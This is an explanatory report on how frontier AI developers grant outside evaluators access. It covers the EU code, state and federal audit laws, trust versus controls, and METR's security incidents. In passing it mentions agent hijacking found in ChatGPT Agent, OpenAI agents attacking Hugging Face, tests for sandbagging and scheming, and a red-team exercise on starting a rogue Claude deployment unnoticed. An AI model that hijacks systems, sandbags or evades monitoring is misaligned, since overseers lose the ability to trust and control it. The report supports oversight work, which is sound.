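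An approved list of interviewees could affect whether an evaluator learns about a problem. Suppose 10 people in a company of 1,000 know about one. An evaluator who interviews 20 employees chosen at random has only about an 18% chance of meeting any of the 10. OpenAI could improve those odds by choosing people who know the subject well, or worsen them by choosing people who will be careful what they say. If any employee could approach the evaluator privately, the evaluator would need only one of the 10 to come forward.

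Under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on the list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee with a concern must therefore be willing to let OpenAI know about the conversation. Reading Slack would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to come forward.

OpenAI has reasons to want some control, since an informal conversation can reveal a trade secret as easily as a safety problem, and some of these evaluators also work with its competitors. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Being able to request other people should help an assessor that already knows whom to ask for.

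## Access required by rule: the EU code of practice and American audit laws

OpenAI decided for itself how much its four assessors would see. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to limit developers' control over such access. The European Union's code of practice provides for evaluator access, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further than either.

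### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act gives few details on how to do this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) provides them. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

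Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks and must not pose materially different dangers. This exception might cover a smaller, cheaper model but would rarely cover a new flagship.

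The second exception applies when a developer looks early for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable in a field with a few dozen organisations, but a developer could also fail to appoint anyone because it offered poor terms. For example, a developer that insisted on removing unfavourable findings could not appoint SecureBio.

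To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. They count as independent under the Code if they have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and the developer does not control their conclusions. They do not need to have worked with the developer before.

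The Code then describes what evaluators should get:

| | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's activations, gradients, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate, the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with "at least 20 business days" appropriate in most cases |
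| Other resources | Computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help with faults that could lower a score |

The code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the access an evaluator should get depends on the question they are trying to answer. An evaluator looking for sandbagging has a good argument for seeing activations, while one measuring how much a model helps a novice may not need them. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are an attempt to make this standard more exact. But the developer applies the definition first and may take security risks into account, so it could offer only black-box access and argue that the test needed nothing more.

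The figure for time is the easiest to check. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives 20 days as an example of a suitable period, but SecureBio got only four days with Astra. This does not prove a breach, because that figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer. However, it shows that a figure in the Code does not guarantee every evaluator that much time.

### Protection after a bad report

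Under the Code, signatories that have released a model also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and do not train models on the tests without permission.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must, among other conditions, not deliberately disrupt the service, not use their findings as a threat, and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the developer can delay or block publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the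 risk.

This is stronger protection than most evaluators have negotiated for themselves. Under Anthropic's first tier, for example, an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. But the promise appears in the Code's rules on released models, and the rules on testing before release have no equivalent. The promise clearly prohibits a developer from cutting off a critic's account, but it may not cover the most likely form of retaliation, which is choosing a different evaluator for the next model.

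Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes what access the evaluators had and whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model. The developer can instead arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had. The regulator should therefore find out if an evaluator had only four days to test a model, even if the public does not.

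### What the Commission can demand

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. The AI Act still binds Meta, but a company that does not sign can show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The Act itself contains no 20-day period and no ban on retaliating against evaluators.

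The Act does give the Commission powers of its own, which it has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk;
- demand access to the model for that purpose, including its source code;
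- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing access.

Only the Commission holds these rights, so METR could not use them to demand access itself. But the Commission could appoint METR's staff as experts, and the developer could not then lawfully withdraw their access. The Commission would decide what they investigated. These powers are new, and it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use them against large American companies.

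The Code may have some influence on companies that never signed it. CSET thought it could indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) has already assessed eight developers against the Code's provisions, including DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies.

### Illinois and California

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already required these companies to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, found the three states' laws very similar apart from the audits. Cooley, another law firm, describes the change as a move from relying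 on companies' own reports to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so embarrassment may deter it more than the fine. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026).

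These are compliance audits. Developers must follow their own published frameworks, so much of an auditor's work will probably be checking whether they did. None of the four assessors in OpenAI's November pilot had that task, so the audits could fill a gap. But a company can pass more easily by promising less, for example by committing to "consider" outside testing rather than to 20 days of it.

California has taken a different approach by setting standards for evaluators without making developers hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day, CIO Dive reported:

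- **SB 813** creates a voluntary framework under which independent verification organisations can assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct it, and the organisations will have to show appropriate expertise, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- **AB 1405** creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

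According to a California Legislature analysis, a 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that a state law requires, and California's frontier AI law requires none. If the final text kept that definition, the registry's rules would affect frontier models only once another law required audits of them.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Trahan introduced in July 2026, is much more specific about what auditors may see. As introduced, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It provides for two kinds of check, and the largest companies would need both.

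| | Annual audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent independent third party | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
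| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, without redactions | The same, including for models used only inside the company |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to the government | The government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months |

For the annual audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results. The bill does not say whether a joint business venture like Accenture's with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. Organisations that want a licence for the ongoing assessments would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry.

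Developers could protect their secrets by making auditors read documents on the premises or by limiting the notes they take. In an ongoing assessment, these restrictions would have to be narrow, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access.

The bill would also let federal officials and participating state attorneys general request a review of a redaction in an assessment report, and the official responsible could read the original. The assessor would have no formal right to start a review.

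The rules on losing a licence might do more to encourage candour. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An assessor that softened its report to please a developer would therefore risk its whole business. Assessors might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

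Charlie Bullock, a researcher quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Industry had objected to the earlier June draft, including its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The bill has not become law. It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

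Since then its sponsors have been rewriting its most disputed part, which concerns state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on audits, transparency and incident reporting. It was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It could therefore have blocked the Illinois audits before the first one took place. On November 19 Trahan published a new summary, which said that stricter state laws would survive, but the full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

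Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that unpassed bills will lapse in January, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of both chambers. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Some federal audit requirement therefore has a fair chance of passing, but its terms could differ a lot from those of the FRONTIER Act.

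### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026, in which the six companies pledged to use an outside auditor or evaluator, is much weaker because the pledge is voluntary and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

OpenAI cited its November pilot as support for its commitments under the accord. The pledge is consistent with four very different sets of terms, so an evaluator can infer little from it about what to expect.

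A voluntary pledge can take effect sooner than a legal requirement. OpenAI named its assessors within two months of the accord, though Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators before it. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

### What a rule can and cannot secure

The binding rules and the Code compare as follows:

| | EU code | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
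| What passes | Model access, information, time and computing power | Access for a compliance audit | Unredacted records, and access to staff and systems |
| Who leads | Evaluators test; the developer selects them | An auditor hired by the developer | The auditor or assessor, within federal rules |
| Who may publish | Evaluators, usually within 30 business days for released models | The law sets requirements for publication | The developer must publish a redacted report |
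| Level of collaboration | Resource exchange | Information sharing | At least information sharing |

The strongest reason to require access by rule is that access then does not depend on a developer's willingness. The four companies in METR's exercise were free to withdraw, but under the FRONTIER Act a very large developer that refused an assessor access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

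Requiring external evaluation also eases METR and Redwood's worry that a critical report would deter developers from inviting evaluators in, because a developer cannot respond to criticism by going without an evaluator. It can still hire a more lenient one next time, so these rules protect evaluators as a group more than any particular critic.

Developers may also accept terms more readily when a rule binds their competitors to them too. OpenAI has endorsed the closely matching state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing.

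Candour is harder to require than access. In 2025 Anthropic corrected its sabotage report after METR pressed it for details about training. A right to see records would not have produced that correction unless METR had known which records to request. A company worried about penalties might have its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as possible. But penalties also make deliberate lies more costly, and the FRONTIER Act would fine the largest developers for material misstatements in their responses to an assessment.

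A law cannot quickly create competent auditors. The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage. Its ongoing assessments would not become compulsory until a year after the first licensed organisation had capacity for a client, and a government office would report every year on whether there were enough licensed organisations. Large consulting firms could fill the gap, but they tend to have more commercial ties to developers than nonprofits do. Giving more organisations unredacted access also increases the risk that secrets will leak.

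The remaining worry is that developers will treat the minimum as the norm. A developer might schedule exactly 20 business days for every test, including a new one that needs 40, or decide that an annual compliance audit makes embedded evaluators unnecessary. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR desks at the company, which goes beyond anything in the Illinois law. But a minimum would still help evaluators who now get less access than it requires.

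A legal minimum can hold back better practice if lawmakers don't allow anyone to exceed it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year bar on new state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Fixing the details of access in law could also hold back better practice, since a law that fixed what was common in January 2026 would have left out white-box access to closed models.

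## Whether trust must come before access

The table compares the main arrangements on the same five questions. It uses earlier dealings between the parties as a proxy for trust, which nobody has measured. The last row describes a legal power that dates only from August 2026.

| Case | What passed | Who led | Who could publish | Earlier dealings | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early model access | METR | METR, under nondisclosure agreements | Few; the team began in 2022 | Limited resource exchange |
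| METR's review of gpt-oss methods | Draft paper, transcripts, details of training data | OpenAI | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Model evaluations since 2023 | Information sharing |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports | Unredacted reports, answers to questions | METR, on arguments Anthropic chose | METR; Anthropic could veto the second review | Model evaluations, comments on drafts | Information sharing |
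| METR's four-company exercise | Internal models, non-public information | METR | METR, subject to redactions | Long with Anthropic and OpenAI; no published evaluations with Google or Meta | Resource exchange |
| British and American institutes on Anthropic's filters | Unprotected models, filter designs and scores | Institutes on attacks, Anthropic on repairs | Unclear | Consultations, then about a year of growing access | Joint testing |
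| CAISI on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access to the product | CAISI on attacks, OpenAI on repairs | Unclear; OpenAI published an account | Over a year of model evaluations | Joint testing |
| METR inside Anthropic | Access close to an employee's | METR | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Several reviews and a three-week placement | Resource exchange |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on one chapter | SecureBio, on Anthropic's text | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | One pilot review | Information sharing |
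| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Testing planned | Not settled | More limited rights than METR's | Commercial partnership | Resource exchange, if testing goes ahead |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, code and records | Apollo, on four agreed claims | Apollo, subject to redactions and the attestation rule | Joint research | Resource exchange |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Transluce, on OpenAI's selection | Transluce, on released models only | None announced | Resource exchange |
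| European Commission | Documents, models and source code on demand | The Commission | Not yet tested | None needed | Resource exchange, if used |

Deep access has usually gone to evaluators that the developer already knew, though Transluce and METR's work with Google and Meta are exceptions. This pattern doesn't show that trust has to come first, because developers may keep working with whoever they worked with before, and the table leaves out any evaluator that asked for access and got none.

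### The case for earning trust first

Closing an evaluator's account achieves very little once a rival knows how a model works or a thief has copied a version without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to prove they can handle privileged access before they get it, and then to receive only the information they need.

An evaluator's mistake may also harm third parties, as in the cybersecurity tests of summer 2026, where OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners. A developer therefore needs to trust an evaluator's competence as well as its discretion.

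The best-known data on trust and earlier dealings come from business. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?* (1995), Ranjay Gulati studied alliances that companies in several industries formed between 1970 and 1989. Some partners used shared ownership, which makes cheating less attractive, while others relied on a contract alone. Partners that had already formed alliances with each other were less likely to use shared ownership. Gulati concluded that familiarity had produced trust, which had replaced some of the safeguards.

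This supports the trust-first view less than it seems to. The companies had to enter their first alliance before they knew each other as partners, and they tended to use heavier safeguards when they did. Gulati also inferred trust from past alliances rather than measuring it directly. Companies that fell out in their first alliance would seldom have formed a second, so the repeat partners were partly selected for getting on.

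### The case for starting small

The management researchers Siv Vangen and Chris Huxham argue that partners don't need to trust each other before they start working together. *Nurturing Collaborative Relations* (2003) describes their "trust-building loop", and *Doing Things Collaboratively* gives a shorter account of it. Vangen and Huxham found that managers often call trust a precondition for working together, but that most partnerships start with suspicion. Many partners can't choose whom they work with, because a government or the market imposes the partnership on them.

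To start the loop, the partners must form some expectation of what will happen, based on reputation, past behaviour or a contract, and be willing to take a risk. They then try something modest that is likely to succeed. Success strengthens their trust a little, which lets them attempt something more ambitious, and so on.

Huxham and Vangen based their theory on 15 years of action research, in which they worked with partnerships as facilitators, consultants and trainers and recorded what managers told them. This is good evidence that the loop describes something managers recognise, but it doesn't show how often the loop works or whether the partnerships that failed had also started small.

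OpenAI's work with CAISI looks a lot like the loop. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had evaluated its models for more than a year before the two expanded the partnership to product security. CAISI then found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers, but after further analysis it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let someone control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

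A finding like this gives the developer a reason beyond discretion to keep working with CAISI, because CAISI has shown that it can also be useful.

Building trust step by step is slow, and Huxham and Vangen accept that it is no use when partners must achieve something major immediately. An evaluator with only a few days before a launch is in that position.

### The case for controls and law

A developer that can limit what an evaluator is able to do has less need to trust it. In *Between Trust and Control* (1998), T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng argued that companies in an alliance need confidence in each other's cooperation, which comes from two sources, trust in the partner's intentions and control over the partner's behaviour. A company with little trust can make up for it with more control. The paper is theoretical and reports no data of its own.

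The Business of Government (2014), summarising research by Peter Oomsels and Geert Bouckaert on public agencies, describes how institutions can give strangers confidence in each other. Contracts, performance standards, audits and a shared profession all help. A developer that has never met a particular government scientist still knows that official secrecy rules bind that person.

Oomsels and Bouckaert also found that partners in many government collaborations have high trust and high distrust at the same time, confident about some parts of the relationship and suspicious about others. Anthropic treats METR's embedded team similarly. It encourages employees to speak to the team as they would to colleagues, but normally withholds the architecture of its models. It is therefore more useful to ask what Anthropic trusts METR with than whether it trusts METR.

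Controls also have drawbacks. Das and Teng thought formal controls could damage trust by implying suspicion, while social controls, such as shared norms, could strengthen it. OpenAI's pilot may show both a benefit and a drawback of formal controls. Apollo had done joint research with OpenAI, but it must still send any follow-up about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The requirement makes a leak less likely but also limits what Apollo can learn.

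A law can force a developer to give access. The European Commission, for example, can demand access to a company's model even if the company does not trust the Commission. But forcing access does not make a leak less likely or less damaging unless the law also requires controls.

### The case against getting too close

The other three positions treat trust as something to build up or replace. Critics of close relationships think a developer can trust an evaluator too much. Trusting an evaluator to keep secrets is harmless, but trusting it to be lenient defeats the purpose of external evaluation. The public would have trouble telling the two apart, because in both cases the developer gives more access and praises the partnership.

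Accounting has had conflicts of interest for decades. According to Tom's Hardware, some critics of Anthropic's arrangement with METR compare it with those conflicts and think only state regulation would solve the problem. A reader made a similar comparison on the forum LessWrong, in response to notes by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on outside risk assessment. The reader cited Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, and said it stayed quiet about Enron's fraud because the client was too valuable to lose.

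Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning but said Redwood was mostly free of it, because the organization depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them.

His answer suggests that depending on a developer compromises an evaluator more than close contact does. An evaluator with other work and funding could spend every day in a developer's office and still be free to publish a harsh report. METR takes no money from developers, which reduces its dependence, but much of its most distinctive work requires unreleased models, which only developers can provide.

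### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer gains 1 from each evaluation and loses 20 if the evaluator leaks. If the developer thinks the chance of a leak is *q*, it expects to gain 1 − 20*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 5%.

The developer has never worked with this evaluator and starts with an estimate of 10% for the chance of a leak. A Beta(1, 9) distribution represents both this estimate and how firmly the developer holds it, as if the developer had already seen ten engagements, one with a leak and nine without. Each clean engagement adds one to the 9. The new estimate is the first number divided by the sum of both, so after *n* clean engagements it is 1/(10 + *n*).

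| Clean engagements | Estimated chance of a leak | Expected value of the next engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −1.00 |
| 5 | 6.7% | −0.33 |
| 10 | 5% | 0 |
| 11 | 4.8% | +0.05 |
| 15 | 4% | +0.20 |

The main weakness of a strict rule that trust must come before access is that it can keep an evaluator from ever building a record. The developer is willing to share after fifteen clean engagements, but if it insists that every engagement have a positive expected value, it will never allow the first one.

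The developer could accept some early losses because it learns from them. If it kept sharing until the first leak and then stopped for good, it would need to plan for at least 47 engagements to gain on average. METR took about two years to publish eleven evaluations in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At that pace, 47 would take more than eight years, so few developers would find this attractive.

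Controls work much faster. If secure computers and limited permissions cut the loss from a leak from 20 to 5, the developer can tolerate a chance of a leak of up to 1/5, or 20%. Its estimate is 10%, so it can start at once, with an expected gain of 0.5, without trusting the evaluator any more than before.

A developer can also accept more risk when the evaluator is more useful. If each evaluation were worth 3 to the developer, it could accept a 15% chance of a leak even without extra controls. CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent may have improved its standing by showing how useful it could be.

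A legal penalty for refusing can make the developer accept the risk of a leak, but it doesn't reduce that risk. Without controls, the first engagement has an expected value of −1, so the developer does better by complying if the penalty is greater than 1. The expected loss from a leak is still 2 (a 10% chance of losing 20).

### Why a clean record may not carry over

The calculation assumes that every engagement carries the same chance of a leak, which is doubtful if the early ones involve only minor secrets. An evaluator that has kept a public model's test scores confidential hasn't shown what it would do with the design of an unreleased model. A dishonest evaluator would have good reason to behave well until it received something worth stealing.

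Honest evaluators face a similar problem, because outsiders have more reason to attack them as their access grows. METR said that the attackers who targeted it in May 2026 may have been looking for access to frontier models. If an evaluator has avoided security incidents while holding nothing worth stealing, that is weak evidence that it can protect something valuable.

The developer also sees only the leaks that someone notices, so a record with no known leaks is weaker evidence than it would be if every leak were detected. METR's stolen key shows how long misuse can go unnoticed.

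Even if the chance of a leak stayed the same, the developer would need a longer record of clean engagements when the stakes are higher. Suppose deeper access doubles the developer's gain to 2 but raises the loss from a leak to 200. The developer can then accept only a 1% chance of a leak, and in the example it would take more than 90 clean engagements to get below that.

A team that has learned in low-stakes work to use codenames and report its own mistakes will probably keep doing so when the secrets matter more. Low-stakes work is therefore a fair test of whether a team is careless, but it gives little evidence of whether the team would resist temptation when the stakes are higher.

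### METR's precautions and two incidents

METR's experience allows a rough test, because it has published both its precautions and two of its failures. In February 2026 it described six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that nobody has to remember it. METR says it also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews them. Its policy warns of easily overlooked mistakes, such as naming a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a public forecasting site about something learned at work.

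The same policy restricts what staff may say about developers. They should base comments on public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to managing some task. The rule is sensible because such a remark could reveal a secret, but it also limits what some of the people who know most about the companies can say about them.

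An outside auditor had also examined METR's security. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* covers the production Inspect Action platform, which METR uses to run evaluations. SOC 2 is a common standard for reporting on a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls at one point in time, not whether they worked over several months.

The first incident began in March 2026, outside the system that the auditor had examined. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's models. METR lost the roughly $600,000 worth of free credits, but the key gave access only to public models, so METR's policy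 of keeping sensitive material away from people who didn't need it seems to have worked.

In May the attackers probed METR's public systems, tried passwords stolen elsewhere and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. Someone had warned METR, which shut down most of its public services and internal access to sensitive data. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for searching a database of unpublished results. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. METR took the tool offline during its initial response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the flaw.

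METR believes that no attacker reached confidential material in either incident. Its account of the first is reassuring because an outside security firm checked the findings. The outcome of the second depended more on luck. Attackers had tried the exposed search tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered how to exploit it. METR had said in February that only people working on a model's evaluation could see its output. In May other people could have seen it, though apparently none did.

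This could reasonably lead a developer to think a leak more likely, because METR came close to having one. The developer might also think METR less likely to mislead it, because METR told the affected company about the theft, kept it informed and later published its own mistakes. METR afterwards hired a head of security, separated its public applications from its internal systems and began monitoring for unusual use of keys.

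In the worked example, a leak after fifteen clean engagements would raise the estimated chance of a leak from 4% to 7.7%, and it would take another fifteen clean engagements to bring it back below 5%. A developer that needed a clean record would stop sharing, but one that had reduced the loss from a leak to 5 could continue.

### What came first

METR's access grew after both incidents. The dates come mainly from METR and the companies' announcements.

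| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 16 to March 16 | Four companies give METR access to internal models |
| March | An attacker steals the key; METR publishes its account of the placement at Anthropic |
| May | Attackers probe METR's systems; METR publishes the Frontier Risk Report |
| June 26 | METR publishes a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 21 to August 11 | A METR researcher works inside OpenAI |
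| August 31 | METR discloses both incidents |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces near-employee access for six METR staff |
| November 16 | OpenAI names METR as one of four embedded assessors |

By October all the companies could read METR's account, and several had seen it before publication. If access required a spotless record, they should have pulled back then.

Earlier trust may explain why they did not. Anthropic had given a METR researcher substantial access to internal systems and made employees available to answer questions throughout a three-week placement. The researcher's job was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment unnoticed. This let an outsider study the weak points of Anthropic's defences, and the placement ended without any reported breach of confidence.

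Controls explain the change at least as well. Both incidents involved credentials or data on systems that METR or its staff ran. The embedded teams mostly work on the developer's premises and devices, so the developer can watch and limit what leaves. METR can see more than before while holding less on its own servers. Deeper access may therefore have made leaks from METR's systems less likely, although the people involved still remember what they learned.

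Outside pressure also increased that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had much more to gain from a credible outside opinion, and Altman had publicly promised embedded evaluators. In the example's terms, the gain from an evaluation rose and the loss from a leak fell. The dates alone are not enough to separate these two explanations.

The other cases are evidence against any simple rule about whether trust must come before access. Google and Meta may have relied on METR's reputation with the other two companies, which is consistent with Huxham and Vangen's loop. OpenAI relied more on firm limits on what Transluce could see and publish.

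A good relationship does not guarantee access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, probably because of US government policy, which the institute could not have changed through good conduct.

Trust can also depend on a few individuals. Huxham and Vangen observed that partnerships are very sensitive to job changes because they often rely on relationships between individuals to get things done. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, METR lost contacts who had worked closely on its Hugging Face investigation.

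The evidence best fits a modest version of the view that trust must come before access. Developers want some reason for confidence before they grant substantial access, but that reason can be a contract, a secure room or someone else's good opinion of the evaluator.

### What the public must take on trust

Like the developer, the public has to rely on people it cannot easily check. Shlegeris asks whether an assessment's conclusion depends on facts the report doesn't state. If an evaluator publishes the relevant facts, readers have to trust that it reported them honestly, but they can judge the reasoning themselves. If it writes only that private information made it confident, they have to trust its judgement too.

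Shlegeris calls the second approach "evidence-laundering", a term he doesn't mean as an insult and plans to replace. The approach lets outsiders benefit from information that a company could not publish, which is part of what Anthropic wants from its embedded evaluators.

The hidden facts can belong to either side:

| Assessment | Whose secrets the conclusion rests on, according to Shlegeris |
|---|---|
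| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | The company's |
| METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring | The company's |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and UK AISI | The evaluator's |
| METR's four-company report | The companies', but only slightly, because it does not say which company did what |
| Apollo's published tests for scheming | Neither's |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Neither's |

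When an evaluator keeps its test questions private, readers have to trust that the questions were good. This is a smaller worry than a company hiding facts about itself, since the evaluator usually has less to gain from a favourable result, but a poor test would be just as hard for readers to spot.

METR tries to reduce the problem by marking where private evidence affected its conclusions, as it did in its 2025 review of Anthropic. Its review of Anthropic's report on automated research drew on an earlier version containing five passages that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers can use these labels to see where they are relying on METR, but they cannot check whether METR was right.

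When a developer trusts an evaluator more, the public may therefore have to accept more without seeing the evidence. If OpenAI shares its most sensitive training records with Apollo, Apollo's conclusion will rest on better evidence, but much less of that evidence may be fit to publish. The public could still assess an evaluator's judgement over time by comparing its past conclusions with facts that come out later. This works best if evaluators make specific claims, such as "the monitoring covered all internal use in October", because these are easier to prove wrong than claims like "the risk is low".

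Shlegeris also distinguishes between evaluators who generate facts, for example by attacking a security system, and those who analyse existing evidence. He thinks the skills are probably different and sees little benefit in one organisation doing both. Splitting the work between organisations could let each hold fewer secrets, so a leak from one would do less damage. However, the analysts would have to trust the first group's results, which adds another step that the public cannot check.

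### Where the positions part

The four positions overlap more than their supporters suggest. Nobody proposes giving a stranger unrestricted access, and the Forum's insistence on proof of security is compatible with audits and secure computers. The most serious disagreement is about secrets that controls cannot contain. A company laptop that stays in the building protects files, but an evaluator can remember a training method and mention it at another company. Earlier trust matters a great deal if an evaluator needs to know such secrets to judge a risk, but many evaluations don't require them. According to ITPro, OpenAI distinguishes investigations that require sustained work with sensitive systems from those that mainly test released models or review public documents.

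People also disagree about who should bear the harm from waiting. In the worked example, the developer considers only its own gain of 1. If the public gained another 3 from the evaluation, the total benefit would be 4 and a 20% chance of a leak would be acceptable. That would justify a law, or at least public pressure. But if a thief could use a leaked model to attack hospitals, the public would share the loss, and the acceptable chance would fall again. The case for faster access is therefore stronger for internal documents, which would mostly embarrass the company if they leaked, than for model weights without safeguards.

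Evaluators could apply some pressure themselves by giving low marks to developers that refuse access. This acts like the penalty in the example, but it can damage the evaluator's credibility. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the project less credible. An evaluator that gives its best guess instead stays credible but lets a secretive company benefit from its silence. The less an evaluator expects developers to open up voluntarily, the more reason it has to assume the worst.

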